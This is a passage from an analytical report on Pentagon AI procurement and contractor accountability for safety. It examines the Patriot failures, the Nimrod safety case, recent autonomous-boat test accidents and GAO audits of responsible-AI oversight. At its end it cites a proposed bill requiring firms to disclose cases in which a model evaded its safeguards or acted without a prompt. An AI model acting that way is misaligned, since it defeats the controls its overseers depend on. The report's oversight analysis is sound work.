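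The memo also allows temporary approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and a purchase counts as a success only once operators can use the system "lawfully and safely". The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members. The Pentagon's software instruction supports the same reading because it includes a human check on safety-critical code.

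Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. On that view, testing is part of delivering a weapon that works, so even a military in a hurry has strong reason to keep it. This argument is more convincing for faults that endanger the military itself than for faults that endanger only civilians.

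Critics can point out that under the memo, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, while the published accounts mention no equivalent requirement for an official who approves a system too readily. If an approving authority has not answered within 30 days, the requester must also notify the defence secretary's office. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

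The critics' reading fits the January strategy better than it fits NSPM-11. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 supports rights and civil liberties in words only. But the memorandum's testing requirements are broad and could have a real effect on safety if the documents it ordered set measurable standards. The January strategy already ties funding and monthly reports to speed. A contractor deciding this year whether to pay for another month of trials knows how the Pentagon will judge the delay, but not whether it will give any credit for the results.

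## What accident investigations and test failures show

Accident records can show what a supplier knew, what the military accepted and who paid afterwards. The best public records concern the Patriot air-defence system in 1991 and 2003 and the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, in 2006. This equipment is older and did not use machine learning. The public knows about failures of newer autonomous systems mostly from journalists, and most of these failures happened in tests.

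### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

A Patriot radar first searches a wide area. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the software predicts where the missile will be next, and the radar processes signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the missile is there, the system tracks it. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on.

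To use this count, the computer had to convert it into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. If one bit holds the sign and 23 hold the fraction, the arithmetic is:

stored value = 838,860 / 2²³ ≈ 0.099999905

error per tick ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

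This is a tiny error, but it accumulates. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the computer's time is wrong by about 0.34 seconds. GAO put a Scud's speed at roughly 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, at which it travels about 575 metres in that time. GAO's own table has a larger shift, which implies a missile moving at about 2,000 metres a second:

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
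|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion. Army officials told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which happens after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted at least five times that far, whatever the missile's exact speed.

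The Army had a warning two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot project office received data that Israeli forces had recorded from their own Patriots, which showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours. A simple calculation would have shown a 50 per cent shift after 20 hours, but officials did not do it because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released a software correction on 16 February, and on 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but did not say how long. Rebooting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

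GAO did not name a contractor or discuss what any firm knew. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) identifies the manufacturers as Raytheon, now RTX, and Lockheed Martin. But the Army's project office was responsible for maintaining the software, and changes to it, including six during the war, went through that office.

The Army was also using Patriot for a job it was not designed for. Engineers had designed it to shoot down aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2 over Europe, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours, the clock error would have shifted the gate by only about 9 metres for an aircraft at that speed, which would hardly have mattered. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place for days, and Scuds flew at Mach 5. A manufacturer in this position could reasonably reply that it had delivered what the government specified, which would also support a defence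 under *Boyle*.

GAO did not mention any payment by a supplier. The Pentagon spent a further $3 billion between 1991 and 2003 on improving Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to a congressional study cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Much of this paid for a capability the Army had never ordered before, so it was not a reward for failure. But it is hard to find any sign that the deaths at Dhahran hurt business for the companies that built Patriot.

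Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones because they feared that these could shut the system down. The Israelis did use them, and without their data the Army might have learned about the drift only from the attack. This kind of recording is even more necessary for a learned model whose performance can change in service.

GAO could explain the failure precisely. Its staff read the programs that controlled tracking, examined the machine instructions that caused the error and redid the key calculations to check the Army's correction. If a neural network had missed the Scud, they probably could not have traced the error to a single instruction.

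### Friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports a third incident, in which a US fighter bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked the fighter.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the loss of the Tornado on a faulty transponder, the device that answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly. According to Aviation Week, it concluded that the Patriot crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures". That finding clears the crew but does not establish whether the procedures were adequate.

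The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, thought the problems went well beyond one transponder. The identification system as a whole had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars, so crews could not easily check a doubtful target against other radar data. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

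That training made sense for the war the designers planned for, in which dozens of missiles might arrive at once and a person would be too slow to respond. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in about 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very small chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile meant that someone was likely to be killed eventually.

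As with the missile launcher, the rating of this hazard under MIL-STD-882E would have depended on the unit:

| Unit | Rate | Category | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Patriot battery deployed (about 60) | About 3 per cent | Probable | High |
| Per coalition sortie (41,000) | About 1 in 20,000 | Remote | Serious |
| Per occasion when a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft (millions, on the panel's estimate) | Possibly under 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium |

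The table is only an illustration, since two events are too few to establish a rate and nobody had these numbers before the war.

It is harder to say what the contractors knew, because the panel's full report is classified. Raytheon briefed the panel on Patriot's performance, and Lockheed Martin briefed it on a planned successor. The published summary does not blame either company or mention any penalty. The panel was not entirely separate from the industry, since its members included people from General Dynamics and SAIC, two other large defence contractors, as well as from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

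The buyer, at least, knew about the identification problem before it went to war. Failed exercises had exposed the problem, but nobody with the authority to pay for a fix had done so. The identification system was separate from Patriot, and many different aircraft carried it, so perhaps no single programme manager had a strong reason to spend money on it.

The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also advised the Pentagon to keep upgrading Patriot for years, because the system would remain its main defence against aircraft and missiles. Government Executive described Patriot as the Army's only operational ground-based system of its kind. A buyer in that position cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers. The Pentagon also had little wish to switch, since the panel judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success"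 because none of the nine missiles did any damage.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the contractor's conduct in far more detail than either public report on Patriot.

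The executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* concludes that fuel probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger came from three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added a second hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Both companies' aircraft businesses later became part of BAE Systems.

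The Ministry of Defence and its suppliers had their best chance to find the flaw between 2001 and 2005, when they drew up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

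BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". One of these was the fire hazard from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

The contractor therefore knew that its analysis was incomplete, but it had never properly assessed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Under a rule like *Boyle*, which depends on whether the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about, that distinction could greatly help the firm's defence. It should not, because a firm paid to look for hazards has failed at the job if it leaves most of them unresolved, whether or not it learned of a specific danger.

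The people who were supposed to check the work did no better. The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge and approved the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ approved them without reading any of them. The ministry's team then classified the fire hazard as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

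The Nimrod safety case is very close to the drone example, in which a contractor could bill the government for safety work that left the risk unchanged. It may have been worse than no safety case, because a thick report gave officials less reason to keep worrying. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He said that authors often made such documents long to justify the invoice, and that audits tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was right.

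Haddon-Cave thought that all three organisations missed the danger because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the paperwork seemed a formality. A long clean record is weak evidence that a rare accident won't happen, and the Nimrod's record was not entirely clean, since a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, a few months before the safety case was complete. The ministry was also trying to cut its logistics organisation's costs by 20 per cent in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* argues that this shifted attention from airworthiness to financial targets. The Pentagon's current drive for speed could distract officials in the same way.

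BAE Systems initially said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ promised to learn from the findings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. In a fuller statement, BAE Systems (2009) accepted "full responsibility for these failings", apologised unreservedly and said it had already made improvements.

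Taxpayers appear to have borne most of the financial cost. In *Jury Finds In Favour Of Family Over Aircraft Accident In Afghanistan*, by the families' lawyers Irwin Mitchell, the father of one of the dead men said that the defence secretary had accepted full liability in December 2007, almost two years before the Review. The ministry had paid about £15 million, with some claims still open, when BBC News published *Families of Nimrod crash victims receive compensation*, which took the figure from a newspaper. It is not publicly clear whether BAE Systems contributed to these payments or returned any of its fee.

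BAE Systems did lose a much bigger piece of Nimrod business when the government cancelled the replacement aircraft, the Nimrod MRA4, in 2010. The government had spent about £3.9 billion on it, the defence minister Jeremy Quin (2021) told Parliament in *Nimrod Aircraft*. Only one aircraft had arrived, and the ministry had grounded it over safety concerns, according to another minister, Dunne (2014), in *Nimrod Aircraft*. The cancellation seems to have been a way to save money more than a penalty for poor safety. Irwin Mitchell's *End to Nimrod programme welcomed by military accident expert* attributes it to the government's plan to save around £2 billion over a decade. Safety problems may have made the MRA4 easier to cut.

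Delays to the MRA4, the replacement aircraft, also contributed to the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that XV230 would probably have left service before 2006 if the MRA4 had arrived on time. This supports the case for faster procurement, since delays can keep dangerous old equipment in use.

The main lasting response was a change in how the ministry supervises safety. The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, and set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010, according to the MAA's presentation *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). Haddon-Cave had wanted the armed forces to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for crews and mechanics, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government rejected the new name. These reforms may well make flying safer, but the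 later fine against Martin-Baker did more to change what a careless supplier has to lose.

### Drone boats off California

In July 2025, the US Navy was demonstrating autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it and jumped over its deck. The boats came from two competing firms, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. David Jeans of Reuters, who obtained videos of the collision, also reported that a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

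One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. L3Harris, a large defence contractor, supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. If this account is right, the fault may not have belonged to one company. The firms could have tested their own products carefully without anyone adequately testing them together. The open interfaces that the Pentagon now wants would make such combinations more common.

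The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Pentagon described its tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, and only its timing suggests a link to the collision. The sum is very small for a company of L3Harris's size.

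Reuters did not report any similar step against the boat builders. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was already producing dozens of boats a month. Saronic had earned at least $20 million from prototype agreements, and investors had recently valued it at $4 billion. The Navy office that bought the boats came under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had also dismissed the office's leader after the Navy's inspector general upheld a complaint against him.

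### Anduril, Shield AI and an Army network

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Anduril's products had failed in several tests. More than a dozen drone boats using its Lattice software failed during a Navy exercise off California in May, and sailors warned that people could die. In the summer, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed fighter, Fury, while it was on the ground. In August, a test of its Anvil anti-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

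The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed or missed their targets in combat. Anduril replied that such setbacks are typical of weapons development and do not point to fundamental flaws in its technology.

That reply is hard to judge from outside, partly because the failures are so different. Any aircraft maker could have an engine damaged, and the damage is not evidence about the quality of the software. A dozen boats failing together is more worrying, because a shared fault in the control software could affect every boat in a fleet. Fury is one of the two designs that the Air Force is buying as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, so Anduril evidently kept its place in that programme despite the engine damage. The Ukrainians, however, stopped using the drones, as they were free to do.

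Forbes reported that a drone made by Shield AI, another venture-backed company, partly severed a service member's fingers during a test. A propeller can cause this injury whatever software steers the drone, so the accident may have little to do with AI. It was still a safety failure, and a guard or a cautious handling procedure might have prevented it. A civilian factory would have to report an amputation to OSHA within 24 hours, but military tests generally fall outside that system.

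Anduril was building a prototype battlefield network with Palantir and other partners when the Army's chief technology officer for the programme rated it as very high risk. According to an internal Army memo from September 2025, which Reuters and Breaking Defense reported the following month, the Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

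Anduril said the memo was an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the memo was part of a process that had helped to find and fix problems. The Army continued with the network.

These were security flaws rather than safety failures, though an intruder on the network could presumably mislead the units that relied on it. The case is also the best example here of effective oversight by a buyer, since a technically competent official examined the prototype and described its flaws in a memo while there was still time to fix them. The public knows about the case only because someone leaked the memo.

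### Is failing early how firms make safe systems?

Anduril's argument has some merit, because a weapon that fails on a test range can teach its engineers something before a soldier depends on it. Some of the tests that engineers have proposed for learned software are designed to make it fail. A supplier with no test failures may have chosen easy tests. If newspapers and members of Congress treat every crash as a scandal, the firms that run the most demanding tests will look the worst.

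A buyer can make the same mistake. In the earlier snow example, a contractor expected to lose $4 million by running a trial that had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a flaw. Suppose the Pentagon would also cancel a contract worth $20 million in profit if the trial exposed the flaw. The expected loss rises to $10 million, so the firm has even less reason to run the trial.

The incentive reverses if the Pentagon imposes the same penalty only for flaws that the firm did not look for and that come to light after delivery. If such flaws always came to light, skipping the trial would cost the firm an average of $6 million in lost profit, compared with $4 million for running it. Many flaws stay hidden, however, which weakens the threat of a penalty. It is therefore unclear whether pausing the L3Harris contract was good for safety. The pause might have taught suppliers to fix their interfaces or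 to avoid demonstrations that could go wrong on camera.

However, several of the reported failures do not fit the argument well. Altius drones had already reached soldiers in a war. BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month while its boats were having accidents in tests, so any design change might also have to be made to boats the Navy had already paid for. The captain of the support boat ended up in the water, whereas a well-planned early test keeps people away from a machine that might fail.

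Finding a failure early helps only if it also leads to a change. Military exercises repeatedly exposed the weakness in aircraft identification before 2003, but Patriot crews still went to war with it. The two drone-boat accidents happened only weeks apart and, according to the same source, had similar causes. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Navy and its suppliers had not fully dealt with the problem after the first accident. A firm that wants credit for failing early could publish, or at least give the buyer, a record of each failure, its cause, the change the firm made and the result of repeating the test. The companies' public replies contained nothing this specific.

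### Who investigated, and what it cost the firms

| Case | Investigator | What became public | Known cost to suppliers | Later orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Army, then GAO | A detailed report within a year | None reported | $3 billion spent on improvements by 2003 |
| Patriot, 2003 | Central Command, Army, Defense Science Board | A summary; the full report is classified | None reported | Panel advised continued upgrades |
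| Nimrod, 2006 | RAF board of inquiry, coroner, Haddon-Cave | A full report after three years | Damage to reputation; any payment unclear | MRA4 cancelled, reportedly to save money |
| Drone boats, 2025 | Not disclosed | Leaked videos and anonymous accounts | L3Harris contract of nearly $20 million paused | No cancellation reported for the boat builders |
| Anduril tests, 2025 | Not disclosed | Press accounts | None reported in the US | Still a supplier of combat drones to the Air Force |
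| Army network, 2025 | Army | A leaked memo | None reported | Army continued the programme |

The public learned much more about the older accidents than about the recent failures, partly because deaths lead to inquiries. The older accidents killed 45 people, while none of the recent reports describes a death in a test. Investigations also take time, and three years passed before Haddon-Cave reported. The Army has investigated military accidents internally for decades, so these six cases do not show that the Pentagon has become more secretive.

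The financial consequences for suppliers are more consistent. In the older cases, no public account establishes that a supplier paid for the harm, even when an inquiry severely criticised it, as happened with BAE Systems. In the recent cases, only one contract was paused. This fits the earlier argument that a contractor usually bears only a small share of the cost of an accident, especially when the buyer has no alternative ready. Firms may still suffer, since settlements can be confidential, a buyer can quietly mark a supplier down in the next competition, and engineers do not like to work for a company whose product killed people.

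The suppliers did not always deserve to pay more. At Dhahran, the Army had changed what the system was used for and had already received the warning. In 2003, a long-neglected identification system contributed to the shootdowns. Only the Nimrod record contains clear evidence that a contractor withheld something important from its customer, and the customer could have found out by reading the reports. Heavier liability for contractors might have helped in the Nimrod case but would probably have helped much less at Dhahran.

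### Why the cases do not add up to an accident rate

Journalists hear about a failure when it produces a video, an injury or an unhappy employee. A classifier that mislabels trucks during a secret trial produces none of these. Journalists also have little reason to cover a drone boat that completes its test without incident. Press reports therefore miss many failures and nearly all successes, and outsiders cannot tell which omission matters more.

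Public databases of AI incidents inherit these problems. *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the drone-boat accidents to software glitches and leaves human error out of its summary. According to the page, an AI system generated that text. The AI Incident Database files the 2003 shootdown of the Tornado under an article from The Register and attributes the missile to the US Air Force, although the Army operates Patriot. These databases are useful for finding cases, but counting their entries mostly measures press coverage.

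Calculating an accident rate also requires the number of test runs, which the Navy has not published. Two drone-boat accidents in 100 runs would be alarming, while two in 10,000 might be quite good for a new type of vessel. Even if the Navy published the number, the accident rate for early prototypes would not predict how finished boats behave in a war.

No public accident rate for military AI appears to exist. The US armed services publish accident rates for many of their aircraft, including some drones, usually per 100,000 flying hours, so this kind of counting is feasible. But those statistics are organised by aircraft type and don't separate crashes caused by software from those caused by worn parts or tired operators.

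## What audits and surveys found about oversight in practice

Journalists usually learn about a weapons test when something goes wrong, but auditors can ask officials on several projects the same questions even if nothing has gone wrong. The fullest such audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the Pentagon's responsible AI policy published on 14 October 2026.

### Ten projects out of 378

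GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components (services, agencies and commands), including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command and some intelligence agencies. Each component answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO updated its project summaries until March 2026.

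| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your team identified risks in using the system in operations? | Six yes, four no |
| Do the project's requirements match the responsible AI tenets? | Four said they did not |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Does your component's guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had done this or started to |
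| Does it set up oversight activities? | Seven had done this or started to |
| Would sharing tools and practices help you apply the tenets? | Six yes |

A team that looks for hazards will normally find some, and MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to record them, so the six teams that had identified risks are not necessarily the ones to worry about. The other four may have found none because their projects were harmless or had barely begun, or because they had not looked very hard.

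The answer about requirements matters most for contractors, because they work to the requirements they receive. NPR, in an article on KJZZ's website, reported that four officials said their requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes made the stronger claim that none of the requirements on those four projects matched the tenets. The tenets are not binding, so neither version means that anyone broke a rule. But if a project's requirements don't mention verification or monitoring, a firm on a fixed-price contract would have to do that work at its own expense.

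Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why three officials did not know about monitoring. Still, monitoring is cheapest to build in early, as the Army found with Patriot's missing data recorder. If a developer provides no way to record a classifier's inputs and the labels it assigned, nobody can later check whether its accuracy has drifted.

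In the survey, Air Force officials wrote that their industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or the models' characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned summary of the study. If that is accurate, it supports the earlier criticism of Hart and colleagues' model, which assumes that a buyer can see the quality of what it gets. The Marine Corps could not use the Pentagon's responsible AI tools on classified systems, where it presumably does some of its most dangerous work.

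### How far the results go

GAO warned that its results do not generalise to the rest of the department. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher, so the survey of ten projects covered less than 3 per cent of them. If GAO had picked the ten at random, three answers of "don't know" would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for all projects. That range understates the uncertainty because GAO did not pick them at random.

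The respondents were government officials, and a contractor's engineers might have answered differently, especially about risks, because they know which failures they decided not to fix. An official who depends on the contractor for that information could report in good faith that a project had no known risks. Officials also had some reason to make their own projects look well run, although several gave unflattering answers.

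The survey closed almost five months before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy made speed the main measure of an AI project, so it can't show whether the strategy has weakened oversight. If anything, it describes oversight when officials had fewer reasons to hurry.

No comparable public survey of contractors' own engineers appears to exist, though one would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask engineers anonymously whether a manager had ever turned down a safety test because of its cost, whether they had seen a failure that the firm did not report to the customer, and whether they knew how to report one themselves. Secrecy rules would limit the detail engineers could give, but they could answer yes or no without revealing how a weapon works.

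### Three people and a council that stopped meeting

GAO also examined the Pentagon AI office's Responsible AI Division, whose staff are supposed to help these projects. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the AI office was restructuring.

Even with ten people, the division would not have inspected each project, because the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI has the AI office write guidance and leaves the components to carry it out. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption of AI by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining rules. These aims conflict when a test shows that a system doesn't work, because the same few people who are supposed to speed up adoption then have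 to slow it down.

The 2022 plan contained 64 lines of effort, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times. That is slow progress for a four-year-old plan, and the 35 finished items could represent less than half of the work because the items vary in difficulty. One of the first things the components finished was appointing people to lead on responsible AI, which is much easier than building a tool that can test a classifier on a classified network.

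The Responsible AI Working Council, the forum where components share information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that during those months they had problems the council could have helped with. For example, while building their own oversight structure, Air Force officials had trouble finding out how other components worked. The gap overlapped with most of the survey period, so some of the poor answers may reflect a temporary lack of help.

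The council is meeting again but has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet. GAO recommended that the AI office write one and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in an email. It had not carried out either by 22 October, only eight days after publication, and did not answer when NPR asked when it would. Its agreement on staffing is hard to reconcile with what its officials told the auditors about the vacancies, unless it intends to meet the need another way, such as by borrowing people from other offices.

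Some older recommendations suggest that agreement can be slow to produce results. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes two that GAO now wants Congress to consider enforcing. One is for the Pentagon to define each organisation's duties when they collaborate on AI, and the other is for it to put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce, with a timeline. In August 2024 the Pentagon planned to label AI jobs in its personnel system by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish the work. As of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. A department that has not identified its AI specialists will struggle to assign one to check a contractor's test results.

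The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found similar confusion earlier. In November 2024, it announced that the AI office was overdue in writing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy. Without these documents, other parts of the Pentagon did not clearly understand the AI office's responsibilities, and its duties became confused with those of the chief information officer. The inspector general was mainly worried that the department would miss out on AI's benefits. The same confusion could also leave a safety problem unaddressed because each office thinks the other is dealing with it.

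### What contracts left out

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an audit that GAO published on 13 April 2026, deals more directly with what suppliers have to do. It covers 13 purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and draws on 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025. Its findings cannot be generalised either, but they show how specific omissions from contracts caused problems.

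The clearest example is Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting objects in images and video. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs part of the work, told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries the agency needed. The agency is now adding performance requirements for the models before it awards follow-on contracts.

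GAO's findings are direct evidence that a single buyer gets only what it puts in the contract, a point that has so far rested mostly on theory. They also show that the buyer can learn, though it took years. GAO did not report that the vague requirements caused an accident, but an office that cannot enforce weekly deliveries would struggle at least as much to enforce careful testing, which is harder to define.

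**Testing.** Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had difficulty deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. Officials at the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, said that AI systems vary too much for any well-defined, universal tests to exist. White House guidance from April 2025 directs agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the data the system will meet in use. For example, to test a classifier meant for northern Europe, the Army would keep its own set of snowy photographs and never show them to the contractor, so that the contractor could not train its model on the test. The guidance does not cover national security systems, however, so officials buying a targeting model would not be required to take this precaution.

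A quick purchase can leave an agency unable to require testing later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted software to help towns plan for disasters. To meet a deadline, it used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one, and that contract's terms did not let it require the vendor to test the software after the award. This was a civilian purchase, but a military office in a hurry could easily make the same choice. GAO also noted that when a vendor offers an AI feature nobody asked for, the contract may have no AI terms, which leaves the agency unprotected if the model becomes less reliable. Firms that develop a product at their own expense and then look for a military customer are especially likely to sell this way.

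Some officials on more established projects told GAO that the government should prioritise owning the data over buying the algorithm. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff to work out which data rights they needed, but still wanted more training afterwards.

These rights affect safety in two ways. If the government can inspect the training images, it can find out, before a model misidentifies a truck, that none of them show snow. If it can also give the images to another company, it can replace a careless supplier without starting again, which makes the threat of losing the contract more believable. Firms understandably object, because a company that spent its own money collecting the images would be giving a rival its main advantage. A right to inspect the data but not pass it on would avoid that problem, but it would not make switching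 easier.

**Service after the sale.** Agencies often bought AI as a continuing service rather than a finished product. Officials on some of the most sophisticated projects thought that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm. This could help safety, because a firm that has to earn its fee every year has a reason to keep its model accurate, at least on whatever the agency measures. But agencies have to budget for that service, and officials at Project Linchpin, an Army programme that provides shared infrastructure for AI, said that government buyers often count the cost of training a model and overlook the cost of supporting it over time. A programme that makes this mistake may well cut monitoring first.

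The Pentagon and the three other agencies were not systematically recording lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require it. If Maven's staff learn from a mistake and write a better clause on model performance, an Army office buying drone software may never see the clause and may repeat the mistake. GAO recommended that all four agencies require such lessons to be collected, and all four agreed. This is probably the cheapest of GAO's proposed reforms. It would also help small procurement offices most, since they rarely have an AI specialist who could write such a clause from scratch.

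### Immature technology on the fast route

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers the cost and schedule of major weapons, and its main findings are not specific to AI. It found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the five-year "middle tier" route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Of eight such programmes still on the route, seven had technology that needed further development. Some programmes were finishing without anything that troops could use.

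GAO argues that a programme with a five-year limit is a bad place to do basic development, even if prototypes exist to try out immature ideas, and that officials could do this work separately until the technology was ready. It recommended that policy require this separation, and the Pentagon agreed.

GAO was concerned about delay, but the combination also raises a safety concern. Congress excluded this route from the law that requires operational testing before full production. If the hard engineering takes four of the five years, the programme has one year left for tests, which managers can shorten more easily than the engineering. Directive 3000.09 would still require some realistic testing of an autonomous weapon.

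The number of staff who would notice the problem is also falling. Most of the programmes GAO reviewed reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing people who left. The Pentagon's central test office has lost about half its staff, and the Responsible AI Division has three people.

But the same review also found that the most expensive major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, which is a strong argument for faster buying. Troops use older equipment during those years, as the Nimrod crews did while they waited for the MRA4.

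### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress from both parties have raised some of these concerns. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, told a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In a letter of 21 September 2026, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that the department's adoption of AI might be outpacing effective governance.

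The most detailed proposal is a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main terms. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. Those companies would have to:

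- describe their security practices and who has access to their models' weights, the numbers that training sets;
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them;
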